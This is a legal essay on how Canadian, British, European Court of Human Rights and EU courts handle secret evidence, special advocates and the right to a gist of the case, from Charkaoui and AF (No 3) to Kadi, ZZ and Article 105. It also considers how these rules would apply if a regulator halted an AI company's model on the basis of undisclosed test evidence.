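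Parliament changed the advocate's access to documents again in 2015, and the government must now give the advocate relevant information it holds even if it does not rely on it. This answers Cameron's second complaint. But the minister can ask the judge for an exemption if the information would not help the named person to be "reasonably informed of the case made by the Minister". An official gave MPs the example of a long report in which only one part concerns the person, according to openparliament.ca. The wording could also cover a document that reveals nothing about the minister's case but helps the defence, such as a note that a different man with a similar name had attended the meeting. The judge sees the document and may ask the advocate for comments, but does not have to.

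### Beyond immigration

In May 2015 an official told a parliamentary committee that special advocates existed nowhere else in Canadian legislation (openparliament.ca, 2015). Other courts could appoint an amicus curiae, or friend of the court, a lawyer who helps the judge instead of representing the excluded party. The Federal Court often chose one from the list of special advocates.

When the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association challenged a decision of the Security Intelligence Review Committee, for example, it received the record with the disputed parts blacked out. Canadian Lawyer reported that the court appointed a lawyer, Ian Carter, as its amicus. In the *AGC Appeal Factum s.38* (2024), the Attorney General of Canada argued that the judge reviewing the decision could read the secret record although the association could not, and that this was not unfair, particularly since the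 association could still object to the judge accepting the material.

That year Parliament wrote general rules for such cases in the Government of Canada's *Countering Foreign Interference Act* (2024). The rules apply well beyond foreign interference, covering court challenges to decisions by federal bodies, except immigration cases and some others listed in a schedule. The Department of Justice Canada's *Questions and Answers* confirms that they do not apply to criminal trials. They came into force in August 2024 and are now part of the Government of Canada's *Canada Evidence Act* (1985), which has not changed since.

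A company that challenged a federal order about its AI model would therefore probably come under these rules. It could not rely directly on section 7 of the Charter, which protects human beings, so the wording of the 2024 rules would matter more to it than the ruling in Charkaoui's first appeal.

The judge may rely on secret evidence that the company never sees, but must give the company a gist that leaves it reasonably informed of the government's case. The judge may also appoint a special counsel, whose powers are much like those of a special advocate, but doesn't have to. The special counsel is entitled only to what the government has filed with the court, the limit Cameron complained about in 2008. A regulator could therefore file its test report but keep the test records, and the special counsel would have to ask the judge for help in getting them.

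In other ways the 2024 rules are better for the excluded party than the security certificate rules. A judge can release information that would harm national security if the public interest in disclosure is greater, perhaps as a summary or under conditions. If the hearing cannot be fair because the company does not know enough about the case, the judge may decide an issue against the government or the whole case in the company's favour. The Attorney General can block disclosure by issuing a certificate that lasts ten years, which a judge may cancel only if the information does not relate to national defence, national security or foreign confidences. Even then, the judge can find for the company if the hearing cannot be fair.

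The debate about telecoms companies comes closest to the position of an AI developer, because it concerns potentially secret orders to private companies. Bill C-26 would have let the government order telecoms companies to protect their networks. A witness told MPs that the minister's power to keep the orders secret appeared to have no limits, and asked them to bring the rules on secret evidence into line with the Canada Evidence Act, according to openparliament.ca. In OpenMedia's *Bill C-26 Joint Submission*, civil society groups asked for a special advocate to test the evidence in court. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

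The government introduced a successor, Bill C-8, that June. MPs considered requiring a judge to approve an order before it took effect. According to openparliament.ca, a witness warned that getting approval would probably take months even in an urgent case, and was not sure the government could use confidential evidence before the judge. If a company challenged an order afterwards, the 2024 rules should give it at least a chance of getting a special counsel, unless the schedule excluded its case.

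### The Canadian and British rules compared

The British column below gives the Special Immigration Appeals Commission's rules as the government left them in 2005. A European ruling in 2009 changed what Britain had to tell an excluded party.

| | Britain's Commission | Canadian security certificates | Other Canadian federal cases since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A panel of three | One Federal Court judge | Usually one Federal Court judge |
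| Who appoints the advocate | The Attorney General; the appellant may choose from a list | The judge, who must normally accept the person's choice | The judge, who may decide not to appoint one |
| What the advocate sees | The closed material that the Home Secretary serves | That, plus other relevant information, unless the judge grants an exemption | Only what the government files |
| Contact after seeing closed material | With the Commission's permission; the Home Secretary may object | With the judge's permission, which should be easy to get | With the judge's permission |
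| Can the judge release harmful material because fairness requires it? | No | No | Yes, but the Attorney General can block it |
| If the party knows too little to answer | No fixed minimum | The government must withdraw the evidence | The judge may decide in the party's favour |

Canada is also stricter about evidence obtained by torture. A Canadian judge in a certificate case must disregard information if there are reasonable grounds to believe it came from torture, whereas the British Commission had to find that it probably did. The Canadian test is easier to meet for an advocate who cannot investigate a foreign prison.

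Advocates in both Britain and Canada must ask permission to speak to the client, so the two countries' rules on contact are much closer than their reputations suggest. In Canada the government must show a real risk before a judge refuses, whereas in Britain it has no general duty to do so before the Commission refuses. How much the Canadian duty helps depends on how often advocates ask and how judges respond, and neither the statute nor the Harkat ruling contains that information.

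The Canadian judge's power to impose silence could be a particular problem for an AI company. Suppose a special counsel got permission to ask an engineer which tools the model had during the company's own tests in March. The judge could forbid the engineer to discuss the question with anyone else at the company. A man asked where he spent a weekend can usually answer alone, but the engineer might need help from the colleague who ran the tests and the person who kept the logs, as well as a week on the company's computers, to answer reliably.

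## 2009 to 2026: the European Court of Human Rights and the right to a gist

The European Court of Human Rights set a similar minimum of disclosure for Britain five years before the Canadian ruling in Harkat's case. The Canadian minimum covers everyone named in a security certificate, but in Europe it depends on what the excluded party stands to lose, and some people there have lost their cases without receiving any gist.

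### What the detainees knew

In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on complaints from eleven of the sixteen foreign nationals whom the Home Secretary had detained without charge after 11 September 2001. The men had already persuaded the House of Lords that the detention law, Part 4 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, was discriminatory. One of their complaints to the Court was that they had been unable to answer the secret case against them before the Special Immigration Appeals Commission. Two had left for Morocco and France before their appeals began, so the Court examined this complaint for the other nine.

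Britain had suspended part of the right to liberty, as the European Convention on Human Rights allows in an emergency. It had not suspended detained people's right to have a court decide whether their detention is lawful, one of the rights on which Chahal had won in 1996. The judges accepted that there was an emergency and that the government had good reason to protect its sources. But because the men had faced long and apparently indefinite detention, the judges held that they were entitled to much the same fairness as defendants in a criminal trial. The government had to disclose as much as it safely could. If it withheld anything, the procedure had to compensate enough for each man to challenge the allegations effectively.

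Under paragraph 220 of the judgment, a special advocate can help make up for the lack of full disclosure by testing the evidence and arguing for the detainee in the closed hearing, but cannot do this "in any useful way" unless the detainee knows enough about the allegations to give effective instructions. The judges considered a hearing fair if the government had disclosed much of the evidence and the decision rested mainly on the open material. A hearing could also be fair if nearly all the evidence stayed closed, provided that the open allegations were specific. For example, a man accused of attending a training camp at a stated place between stated dates could show that he had been somewhere else, without knowing who had reported him. But the hearing was unfair if the open case consisted purely of general assertions and the Commission had relied "solely or to a decisive degree" on closed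 material.

The detainee is therefore entitled to know the allegation but not necessarily the evidence or its source. If the man in Ian Macdonald's example had been told a date and a place, he could have directed his special advocate to the staff records at Currys.

The judges applied the test to each of the nine men, whom they identified only by number.

| Applicant | What he knew from the open case | Could he challenge it effectively? |
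|---|---|---|
| First | Large sums had passed through his four bank accounts, and he had allegedly raised money for terrorist groups | No, because the evidence linking the money to terrorism was closed |
| Third | He allegedly belonged to a Tunisian extremist group and was in contact with extremists whose names he did not know | No, the allegations were too general |
| Fifth | He allegedly belonged to two Algerian groups, supplied false documents and helped people travel to training camps | No, the allegations were too general |
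| Sixth and seventh | They had allegedly helped to buy satellite phones and other equipment worth about £229,000 for extremists | Yes |
| Eighth | He had allegedly advised people linked to al-Qaeda and approved of killing Jews and Americans in speeches at a London mosque | Yes |
| Ninth | He allegedly raised money through fraud, had been at a camp in Dorset with other suspects, and kept a phone bill in the name of a man arrested in Spain | Yes |
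| Tenth | He allegedly raised money through fraud, and police had found about forty blank French documents on him | No, because the evidence linking the fraud to terrorism was closed |
| Eleventh | Georgian police had found him with phone numbers linked to named suspects, and he later had a false passport showing a suspect's photograph | Yes |

The judges found the hearing fair for the ninth applicant but not for the tenth. The government accused both of committing fraud to pay for terrorism, and there was open evidence of fraud against both. The ninth also knew some of his alleged links to terrorists, so he could try to explain the phone bill. The tenth did not know how the government connected his money to terrorism. He did know he was accused of attending a meeting at a London mosque in June 2001 where people made threats against a summit in Genoa, but this was not enough, because the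 main allegation concerned the money. Precise detail about a minor allegation does not satisfy the test if the government is vague about the one that decides the case.

The strength of the secret evidence made no difference either. In the third applicant's case, the Commission had been careful to rely only on material that it thought could have no innocent explanation. The Strasbourg judges, who did not see that material, still found his hearing unfair.

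An AI company could easily end up in the first applicant's position. Just as he did not need a gist to know that money had passed through his accounts, a company may not need one to know its model's score on a published test. But it might not know why the regulator thinks the score shows that the model could help an attacker, which could be the point it most needs to dispute.

### How the House of Lords applied the rule

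When Britain gave up detaining foreign suspects in 2005, Parliament let the Home Secretary impose control orders instead. These could include curfews, electronic tags and limits on visitors and phone calls. They applied to British citizens as well. The Home Secretary needed reasonable grounds to suspect that the person had been involved in terrorism-related activity. A High Court judge then reviewed the order, using closed material and special advocates. By June 2009, 38 people had been under control orders and seven of them had absconded.

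The leading case, the House of Lords' *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), usually called AF (No 3), concerned three men. AF, who had British and Libyan nationality, knew that the government accused him of links with extremists, and showed that his links with the people it named were innocent. Both sides agreed that the open material did not justify his control order. AN, a British citizen deported from Syria, faced general allegations about planning attacks. AE, an Iraqi, could do little but deny the open case's allegations that he had "a considerable jihadi pedigree" and had taken part in terrorist training and activities.

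In a 2007 appeal, most of the Lords had thought that such hearings could sometimes be fair even if the person did not know the essence of the case. They left unclear whether a judge could confirm an order simply because he was sure that the secret evidence could not be answered. AF's judge had been "quite sure" of this about one part of the case, although he also found that AF's special advocates had been ineffective without instructions. The Court of Appeal decided that judges could properly ask what difference disclosure would have made. The Strasbourg ruling came on 19 February 2009, just before the Lords heard the three men's appeals.

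All nine Lords allowed the appeals. Lord Phillips held that the person must have enough information to give effective instructions, "however cogent the case based on the closed materials may be". Lord Hope added that this applied even if the judge thought the person had no conceivable answer.

The Lords disagreed about the reasons for this. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Sedley had argued that a judge who has heard only one side can never know what difference disclosure would have made. He wrote that most barristers have seen apparently conclusive evidence collapse after ten minutes of well-informed cross-examination. Lord Hope saw much force in this argument. Lord Phillips was less convinced, because he thought some secret evidence was so strong that the person could not possibly dispel a reasonable suspicion. But suspicion could also rest on a fact that officials had misunderstood,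 and a judge could not always tell which kind of case it was. He also thought that a suspect's family would resent restrictions imposed without explanation, and that the public would lose confidence in courts that asked them to take justice on trust.

He stated the rule cautiously, though, saying a party must know the essence of the case "at least where he is at risk of consequences as severe as" those of a control order. That left later judges to decide how much a party must be told when the consequences are milder.

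### The cost of the rule

The main objection is that some dangerous people will go free because the government cannot summarise the evidence against them without giving away its source. Suppose an informant hears a man describe a plot at a dinner with three other guests. Other intelligence supports the report, and the judge who reads it all is certain that it is true. If the man learns what he is supposed to have said and when, he can work out who told the authorities. The government then has to either drop the case or expose the informant. The rule may therefore protect a man best when the informant is close to him, because that is when a gist is hardest to give.

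Lord Hoffmann thought the Strasbourg ruling was wrong and might well destroy the control order system, and he accepted it only because Britain had agreed by treaty to be bound by the Court's decisions. He said that charges that look unanswerable do sometimes turn out to have an answer, but that this is rare and every procedure carries some risk of a wrong result. He also argued that the numbers matter when people say it is better for ten guilty men to go free than for one innocent man to be convicted, because a system that freed a thousand guilty men might not adequately protect the public.

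The government's lawyers had argued in Strasbourg that an absolute right to disclosure would override other people's right to life. Mr Justice Mitting, a High Court judge, had also worried that requiring a gist could make control orders unworkable in a significant number of cases, although he thought the law required one.

The rules on disclosure increased the number of hard cases. According to the special advocates, whose account Lady Hale set out, judges treated any disclosure to the suspect as disclosure to the whole world when deciding what to release. Information stayed closed even if it would only strengthen a suspicion he already had about its source, for example that his phone was tapped. Like the Commission, judges did not weigh secrecy against fairness, and they upheld the vast majority of the government's objections. A judge would therefore often have to approve the secrecy first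 and then tell the Home Secretary that the order could not stand unless some of the material was disclosed.

Lord Hope answered the objection by saying that if many cases could not meet the standard, "the fact must simply be faced that the system is unsustainable". Lady Hale pointed out that the government could consider suspending the right to a fair hearing, as the Convention allows in an emergency, and answer for that decision openly. This seems to me a better argument than Sedley's, since it does not depend on judges being unable to recognise strong evidence. It still leaves the public exposed in the meantime to someone who may be dangerous.

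Control orders survived the ruling, but a Home Office spokesman told The Independent that the government might be forced to revoke orders it considered necessary. According to the Court of Appeal (2010), the Home Secretary then revoked some people's orders instead of telling them more about the case against them. The court held that courts should have quashed those orders from the dates they were made, because they had breached the right to a fair trial from the start.

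In other cases the Home Secretary tried lighter restrictions. Two men known as BB and BC had been under control orders since February 2009. As the High Court (2009) recorded, Mr Justice Mitting decided in October that they had to receive more information. The Home Secretary refused to disclose it on national security grounds, revoked the orders and imposed lighter ones the same month. The government argued that the new restrictions were too mild to require a gist, but the High Court rejected that argument.

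Lord Carlile's *Fifth Report of the Independent Reviewer* (2010) listed twelve control orders then in force. In 2011 Parliament replaced control orders with somewhat milder measures, to which the AF minimum also applies. Lord Hoffmann correctly predicted that the government would lose some cases because of the rule, but if he expected it to lose them all, he was wrong. Nobody outside the closed hearings can say how many of the people whose orders ended were dangerous.

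### Cases in which courts have accepted less

Kashif Tariq became a Home Office immigration officer in April 2003, after passing a security check. In August 2006 police arrested his brother and his cousin during a major counter-terrorism investigation. As the UK Supreme Court recounted, the Home Office suspended Tariq nine days later and withdrew his security clearance that December. He brought a claim for race and religious discrimination in an employment tribunal. The Home Office wanted to defend itself with closed material.

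The Court of Appeal ruled that Tariq, like AF, had to be given enough detail to instruct his lawyers. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court overturned that ruling by eight votes to one. UK Human Rights Blog's *Rules allowing closed procedure in employment cases do not breach fair trial* (2011) explains that the majority looked to Strasbourg's approach, under which national security may sometimes justify deciding a claim without telling the claimant everything.

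Lord Mance stressed that the Strasbourg detainees had faced long imprisonment, whereas Tariq had not lost his liberty. Lord Hope thought it was a matter of degree. He gave great weight to protecting the vetting system, and thought the procedure could somewhat reduce Tariq's disadvantage. Lord Kerr, who dissented, thought that using evidence in court while withholding it from one party breached a fundamental right, and that only the clearest legislation could permit it. The European Court rejected Tariq's complaint as inadmissible in 2018.

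The distinction between liberty and employment is not easy to justify. A false report can end a career, and the person it concerns is just as likely as someone under a control order to know why it is wrong. But the majority had two reasons that don't apply to control orders. Tariq had taken a job that he knew required security clearance, and he was the one bringing the claim. If the Home Office had to disclose its sources or lose, anyone refused clearance could force that choice on it by suing.

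The European Court went further in 2017, in a ruling that Preziosi (2017) called controversial. Václav Regner was deputy to a senior vice-minister at the Czech defence ministry until the National Security Authority revoked his clearance in 2006. According to Preziosi, the revocation decision did not state the facts behind it. Regner challenged it in court, but neither he nor his lawyer could see the intelligence, and there was no special advocate.

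In *Regner v. the Czech Republic* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found, by ten votes to seven, no breach of Regner's right to a fair hearing, although it described the secret information as decisive. It asked whether the proceedings as a whole had preserved the essence of the right. The Czech courts were independent, could read every classified document and could decide whether the secrecy was justified. They could also annul the decision against him if the evidence did not support it, and the European Court was satisfied that they had used these powers properly. It added that it would have been desirable for the Czech courts to explain, at least briefly, what they had checked and what the accusations were.

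Regner was in a worse position than the third applicant in 2009, who had a special advocate, yet Regner lost and the third applicant won. The difference lay mainly in what was at stake. The judges in Regner's case also relied on a conscientious judge who reads everything but hears only one side. The 2009 ruling had treated that safeguard as insufficient, and Chief Justice McLachlin had rejected it in Charkaoui's case.

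The Court returned to the question in Muhammad and Muhammad v. Romania (2020). Two Pakistani students living legally in Romania learned that the authorities wanted to expel them as a threat to national security. The authorities told them the numbers of the legal provisions but not what they had allegedly done. Their lawyers had no clearance to read the file. Soon after the first court hearing, the intelligence service issued a press release that gave more detail about the case than the Romanian court had given the students.

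The Court decided the case under a separate protocol that protects foreigners from expulsion without a proper procedure. Britain is not a party to it. The judges first asked whether an independent authority had found the secrecy necessary. They then asked whether other safeguards made up for it, and considered:

- how much the person had learned about the facts alleged, and whether a judge had decided what could safely be released;
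- whether anyone had explained how the procedure worked and what rights the person had in it;
- whether the person had a lawyer, and whether that lawyer could see the classified file or speak to the client after seeing it;
- whether an independent body could examine the secret evidence, check that it was reliable and cancel the expulsion.

The less the person knows, the stronger the other safeguards must be. The students won because they had been told almost nothing and the other safeguards were weak. The judges did not say that every foreigner facing expulsion must be given a fixed minimum of information, as the court had required for the detainees in 2009. A joint dissent in the case, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, recalled that Regner had also faced serious limits on a fair hearing, including that neither he nor his lawyer could see the classified documents.

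This more flexible test helps a government with a sensitive source, because the government can offer a better advocate or a more powerful judge in place of a gist. But it makes the outcome much harder for the excluded party to predict. Someone in AF's position can say before the hearing what he must be told, while someone in the students' position may have to wait for an appeal to find out whether the safeguards were good enough.

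### Would a company facing a halt be owed a gist?

A company can claim the right to a fair hearing under the Convention if the dispute concerns its civil rights, as a dispute over an order to withdraw a product normally would. A company asking for permission to release a model has a harder argument, since the regulator might have discretion to refuse. But the Court has become more willing to apply the right in such cases. LawEuro's *Procedural rights. Right to a fair hearing in civil proceedings* describes a dispute over public funding in which the applicant had no right to the money. The judges reconsidered their earlier, stricter approach in light of Regner's case and held that the right to a fair hearing applied.

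The next question is whether the company would be owed the firm minimum in AF or the weaker protection in Regner. No one goes to prison when a regulator stops a model, which favours the weaker protection. But Lord Phillips spoke of consequences as severe as those of a control order, and did not limit the rule to cases about liberty. In 2010 the Court of Appeal applied the AF minimum to Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the Treasury had shut out of Britain's financial sector. A company that had to withdraw its main model from every customer could make a similar argument. If the regulator only delayed one feature for a month, a British judge might well find Tariq's case a closer comparison.

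The company's relationship with the regulator might matter too. Tariq and Regner held posts that required security clearance. If a government required a licence to release powerful models and made secret testing a condition of it, the government could argue that the developer, like them, had accepted the terms. An order imposed on a company that had never agreed to secret testing looks more like a control order. The government might therefore owe less disclosure under a licensing scheme than under an emergency power, even if the company lost the same amount of money.

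Under the weaker version a company would still have some protection. In *Aydoğan and Dara Radyo Televizyon Yayıncılık Anonim Şirketi v. Turkey*, the Turkish authorities had refused a broadcasting company a security clearance. The Turkish court relied on documents the company had not seen, even in summary, and did not assess the substance of the case. The European Court of Human Rights contrasted this with Regner's case and found a breach of freedom of expression. An AI company could use the ruling to challenge a court that simply accepted a regulator's secret finding, but it would help less if a judge had read the test report carefully and agreed with it.

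The objection about dangerous people going free is weaker for AI in one respect, because a regulator can often test a model again, whereas the Home Secretary could not repeat the dinner at which the informant heard the plot. If the regulator cannot summarise its first test without exposing secrets, it may be able to run another that it can describe to the company. A new test would not help with an allegation about the past, such as an employee's report that the company had hidden a training run. The company would then need the date and the place as much as any of the detainees did.

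An accused state could not rely on any of these rulings, because the Convention protects people, companies and other private bodies against states.

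## 2008 to 2026: EU sanctions after Kadi

In the British cases that went to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, a judge had read the secret evidence. EU courts often had not, because the governments behind EU sanctions kept the evidence to themselves. In 2008 the European Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which is the EU's highest court and separate from the Strasbourg court, had to decide what judges should do about an accusation when no one would show them the evidence for it.

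### The first Kadi judgment

On 12 October 2001 the US Treasury named Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a terrorist, and the United States asked the United Nations to act. Five days later a committee of the UN Security Council added him to its list of people associated with Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda or the Taliban. Every UN member had to freeze the assets of anyone on the list. The EU did this through a regulation, a law that applies directly in all its member states, and added Kadi's name on 19 October without telling him why.

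Kadi went to court that December. In 2005 the lower EU court, now called the General Court, dismissed his claim. It held that the EU had to carry out the Security Council's decision, so judges could check the regulation only against the few rules of international law that no state may ever break. He appealed, as did Al Barakaat, a foundation in Sweden that the committee had also listed.

The European Court of Justice annulled the freeze in September 2008. EU authorities had argued that the UN had its own procedure for removing people from its list, but the judges thought this offered far too little protection. The committee decided by consensus, so any member could block a removal, and listed people could not argue their own cases or insist on knowing the reasons. The judges stressed that they were reviewing only the EU's regulation, not the Security Council's resolution, which kept its force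 in international law.

The Council, where member states' governments take EU decisions, had given Kadi no evidence. It gave the judges none either, arguing that they could not investigate such evidence. The judges concluded that they had no means of reviewing the freeze and that the Council had breached Kadi's rights to be heard and to an effective remedy.

The judges left the freeze on Kadi's funds in place for up to three months so that the Council could correct its procedure, according to the European Court of Justice's *The Court annuls the Council regulation* (2008). Kadi might otherwise have moved his money, and the accusations might still prove justified. The judges also accepted that an authority need not warn anyone before a first freeze, because a freeze only works as a surprise, but it must give its reasons as soon as possible afterwards. An AI regulator could use the same argument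 to lock down a dangerous model without notice, but not to withhold its reasons once the order was in force.

### The summary of reasons

In October 2008 the UN committee released a summary of its reasons, a few paragraphs long. The European Commission, the EU's executive, sent it to Kadi on 22 October and gave him until 10 November to reply. He replied on the last day, asking to see the evidence and enclosing documents showing that Switzerland, Turkey and Albania had each dropped a criminal investigation of him. The Commission renewed the freeze on 28 November and backdated it to May 2002. It answered his comments ten days later, on 8 December.

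The General Court annulled the new freeze in 2010, finding that the Commission had respected Kadi's rights only superficially. The Commission, the Council and Britain appealed, with the support of thirteen other governments. In July 2013 the European Court of Justice dismissed the appeals in *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013) but corrected the lower court's reasoning. The Commission had never had any evidence apart from the summary. The judges held that the Commission did not breach Kadi's rights merely by failing to disclose documents that only the UN committee or the accusing government possessed, but that it still had to justify the freeze without them.

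The judgment sets out a procedure that runs roughly as follows:

1. The authority tells the person the specific reasons for the measure. In a case like Kadi's, this means at least the UN committee's summary.
2. The person answers, and the authority examines the answer carefully and impartially. If it wants to keep an existing freeze, it must do this before it decides. It may need to ask the UN committee, and through it the accusing government, for more information.
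3. If the person sues, the court asks the authority for evidence where it needs it, secret or not. The authority has to show that its reasons are well founded. The person does not have to prove that they are false.
4. If the authority does not produce the evidence, the court decides on what it has, which is the summary, the person's answer and supporting documents, and the authority's reply. It disregards any reason that this material does not support.
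5. If the authority produces evidence but wants to keep it from the person, the court decides whether the secrecy is justified. If it is not, the authority must disclose the evidence or do without it. If it is, the court may have a summary disclosed, and must consider how far the evidence loses value because the person could not comment on it.

A court will uphold the freeze if at least one reason is specific, supported by evidence and serious enough on its own, even if all the others fail.

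The fourth step works much like public interest immunity, since evidence that the judges have not seen does not count. Here, though, the accusing side itself can choose to keep evidence secret, in which case it cannot use that evidence to prove its case.

### The five reasons against Kadi

The committee's first allegation was that Kadi had founded and directed the Muwafaq Foundation, which it linked to an organisation that bin Laden had helped to set up. The committee said the foundation had joined al-Qaeda after June 2001. Kadi agreed that he was a founding trustee, but produced the foundation's constitution to show that it was a charity. He also produced documents indicating that it had stopped operating by 1998. The Commission answered that an organisation could have joined al-Qaeda even after its activities had stopped, because it still existed in law. The judges found no evidence of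 any link to terrorism.

The second concerned Al-Ayadi, whom Kadi had hired in 1992 to run the foundation's European offices after a financier who had fought beside bin Laden recommended him. Kadi did not dispute this. He said that the work was to help refugees from the Balkan wars, and that in 1992 he had no reason to suspect either man, since the UN did not list them until 2001 and 2002. The judges thought that these facts might have been enough to justify first listing Kadi, but that without further support they were not enough to keep him on the list in 2008, sixteen years after the hiring.

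In the third, the committee relied on a 1995 statement, reportedly by the leader of an Egyptian militant group, that the foundation supported fighters in Bosnia. Kadi said he did not know the man, which the Commission considered irrelevant. The judges had no evidence with which to check whether the leader had made the statement or whether it was true.

The fourth allegation was that an attack on an American facility in Saudi Arabia "may have" been planned at a Sarajevo bank in which Kadi was a major shareholder. He produced auditors' reports and a financial analysis made for a Swiss magistrate, none of which suggested that the bank had funded terrorism. He added that the Saudi authorities would surely have questioned him, as the bank's Saudi owner, if they had suspected such a plot. The General Court had considered the allegation too vague. The higher court found it specific enough, because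 it named the bank and described the plot, but found no evidence to support it.

The last allegation was that Kadi's companies in Albania had passed money to extremists. The committee did not name the companies or the extremists, or give any dates. This was the only allegation that failed because it was too vague.

Maya Lester, one of Kadi's barristers, wrote in European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) that the judges may have gone further than the General Court towards reviewing the basis for the UN's own decision. They had not seen the UN committee's secret file. Kadi answered the allegations in detail, but he won mainly because nobody offered any proof to rebut his answers. The court therefore did not decide whether the file justified the allegations. The UN had already lifted its sanctions on him the year before, according to FDD's *Europe's Top Court Rejects Sanctions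 Against Saudi Businessman* (2013). The court thought a ruling still mattered because it could help to restore his reputation.

An AI regulator could easily end up in the Commission's position. Suppose an international evaluation body, relying on one government's intelligence, reports that a company's model has crossed a capability threshold, and a European regulator halts the model on the strength of a one-page summary. If the company gave a serious answer, the regulator might have to ask the body for proof, and a court would disregard any allegation the regulator could not support. The company would not have to prove that its model lacked the capability, which would help it greatly, because failed tests can't quite rule out that a better tester would succeed. However, the court's order would bind only the regulator, so the international finding would stand and other countries could keep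 acting on it.

The judges' treatment of the 1992 hiring suggests the standard may also rise with time. A regulator might be able to stop a model on the basis of a preliminary test but need stronger evidence to keep it off the market a few years later.

### Fulmen and the argument for secrecy

Fulmen, an Iranian company, was in a similar position to Kadi, except that the EU had made the accusation itself. The Council froze the funds of Fulmen and its majority shareholder, Mr Mahmoudian, because it believed they were linked to Iran's nuclear programme. The General Court annulled the freeze because the Council had not produced enough evidence (Turmo, 2013, *The ECJ further clarifies the standard of proof required for restrictive measures*). The Council appealed and lost in November 2013.

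UK Human Rights Blog's *CJEU sets itself against secret “nod and a wink” justice* (2013) reports findings that the Council had produced so little evidence that Fulmen and Mahmoudian could not defend themselves and the judges could not tell whether the freeze was justified. It calls the Council's position fairly extraordinary. A government that held the evidence could have sent it to the court in Luxembourg, and the judges could then have considered how much of it Fulmen should see.

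A serious argument against ignoring evidence the judges have not seen is that doing so would protect the companies that hide their work best. A company that helps to build a secret nuclear plant leaves little for journalists to find. The proof may come from one country's spy, and that country may not want to share it with the ministers of every other member state, let alone with a court.

In Kadi's appeal, the governments had also argued that accusing states give their information to the UN in confidence, and that sanctions targets could use a leak to evade the measures. They said an asset freeze is a temporary precaution, not a punishment, and that judges should intervene only when an authority has made an obvious mistake. The court answered that secrecy is not a valid reason to withhold evidence from judges. It added that a long freeze disrupts a person's work and family life and publicly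 marks them as a suspect.

The governments had a reasonable practical complaint in 2013. The EU courts did not yet have a procedure for relying on evidence that one side could not see, so a state that sent its intelligence to Luxembourg had to trust the judges to improvise one. But that does not justify upholding a freeze that the court cannot check. M's special advocate in Britain could expose exaggeration because he had the government's documents. Nobody could have done the same for Fulmen if the Council had exaggerated.

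The EU could still impose nuclear sanctions after the ruling. On the same day, the court upheld a freeze on another Iranian company, Kala Naft, as Agence Europe's *Freezing of Kala Naft funds (Iranian nuclear company) justified* (2013) reported. The General Court had annulled that freeze too, but this time the Council won on appeal.

An AI company accused of supplying chips to a hidden data centre would be in much the same position as Fulmen. If the evidence were an intercepted message that one government refused to release, the company would probably win in an EU court, even if it had supplied the chips. Iran, whose dispute was with international nuclear inspectors, could not take its complaint about undisclosed documents to a court like this.

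### ZZ and the essence of the grounds

Kadi and Fulmen won because the judges lacked evidence, but in the case of a man known as ZZ, British judges had the evidence and the question was how much of it he had to be told. According to the legal scholar van Harten, ZZ had French and Algerian nationality and had lived legally in Britain with his family from 1990 to 2005. While he was in Algeria in 2005, the Home Secretary cancelled his right of residence. When he returned in 2006, the Home Secretary refused him entry on public security grounds. ZZ challenged the refusal before the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, and the case reached the Court of Appeal, which asked the European Court of Justice what EU law required.

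The ruling in *ZZ (France)* came in June 2013, six weeks before the second Kadi judgment, which borrowed heavily from it. According to WLR Daily's *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), a national court must limit secrecy to what is strictly necessary and must in every case make sure that the person learns the essence of the grounds for the decision. The state has to prove that fuller disclosure would harm its security, as the Human Rights Law Centre's *Security concerns don't trump basic procedural rights* explains, and the court must check this for itself.

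Like the Strasbourg ruling of 2009, this one separates the grounds from the evidence for them. In an AI case, the grounds might be that a particular model had found and exploited weaknesses in a water company's control systems. The evidence would be the test records, the tester's name, or a message from an employee. The regulator could keep this evidence secret if a court agreed that disclosure was too dangerous, but it would still have to state the accusation.

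Sometimes stating the accusation reveals the source, as with the plot described at a dinner with three guests. When ZZ's case returned to Britain, the Court of Appeal held that even then, the need to protect confidential evidence could not justify withholding the essence of the grounds from the person (WLR Daily, *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)*, 2014). A government unwilling to disclose that much has to give up the decision.

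ZZ was not in prison or under a control order when he won this right. Whether the European Court of Human Rights guarantees a firm minimum depends on what the person stands to lose, and it later decided Regner's case without applying one. EU law may therefore give a company more than the Convention does. But ZZ was an EU citizen relying on a right to enter a member state, and a court might treat a ban on a product differently. Britain has since left the EU, so the ruling would now help a developer in Paris more than one in London.

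### Article 105

In 2015 the General Court changed its rules so that it could rely on evidence that one side had not seen. *EU Closed Evidence by Stealth* (Abazi and Eckes, 2018) traces the change to the sanctions cases. National authorities did not trust the court with their secrets, and the court kept annulling sanctions because it had not seen the information behind them. The campaign group Statewatch warned in *Secret justice inside the EU courts* that the change would weaken due process and strengthen executive power. Abazi and Eckes write that when human rights groups raised concerns, the court's president rejected their "interference".

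Article 105 of the EU General Court's rules of procedure (2024) sets out the procedure for material whose disclosure would harm the security of the EU or a member state, or the conduct of their international relations. A party that wants to rely on such material submits it to the court separately, with an open application explaining why it must stay secret. The application can include reasons supplied by the member state that provided the material. The court can also request such material, and formally notes any refusal.

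The judges then decide whether the material is relevant and whether it has to be secret, without showing it to the other side. If they think it can safely be disclosed, they ask the party that produced it for permission. If that party refuses, they return the material and ignore it.

If the judges agree that the material is secret, they weigh the right to a fair hearing against security and issue a reasoned order. The order might require a summary that contains the essential content and lets the other side respond "to the greatest extent possible". The party that produced the material has two weeks to withdraw it. If it does not, and the judges consider the undisclosed material essential to the case, they may base their judgment on it, but only as far as strictly necessary. They must take into account that the other side could not comment on it.

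The article does not provide for special advocates. The judges may order procedures that it does not list, so they could perhaps let a cleared lawyer see the material, but nothing obliges them to. Otherwise they have to test the evidence themselves, as Canadian judges did before 2008. An EU judge could ask why a regulator's report gave two different scores for the same model, but would be less likely to realise that the testers had used outdated tools.

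The EU General Court (2016) adopted security rules for secret evidence, modelled on those for documents that the EU classifies as secret. The court marks the evidence "FIDUCIA", and the mark stays on it through any appeal.

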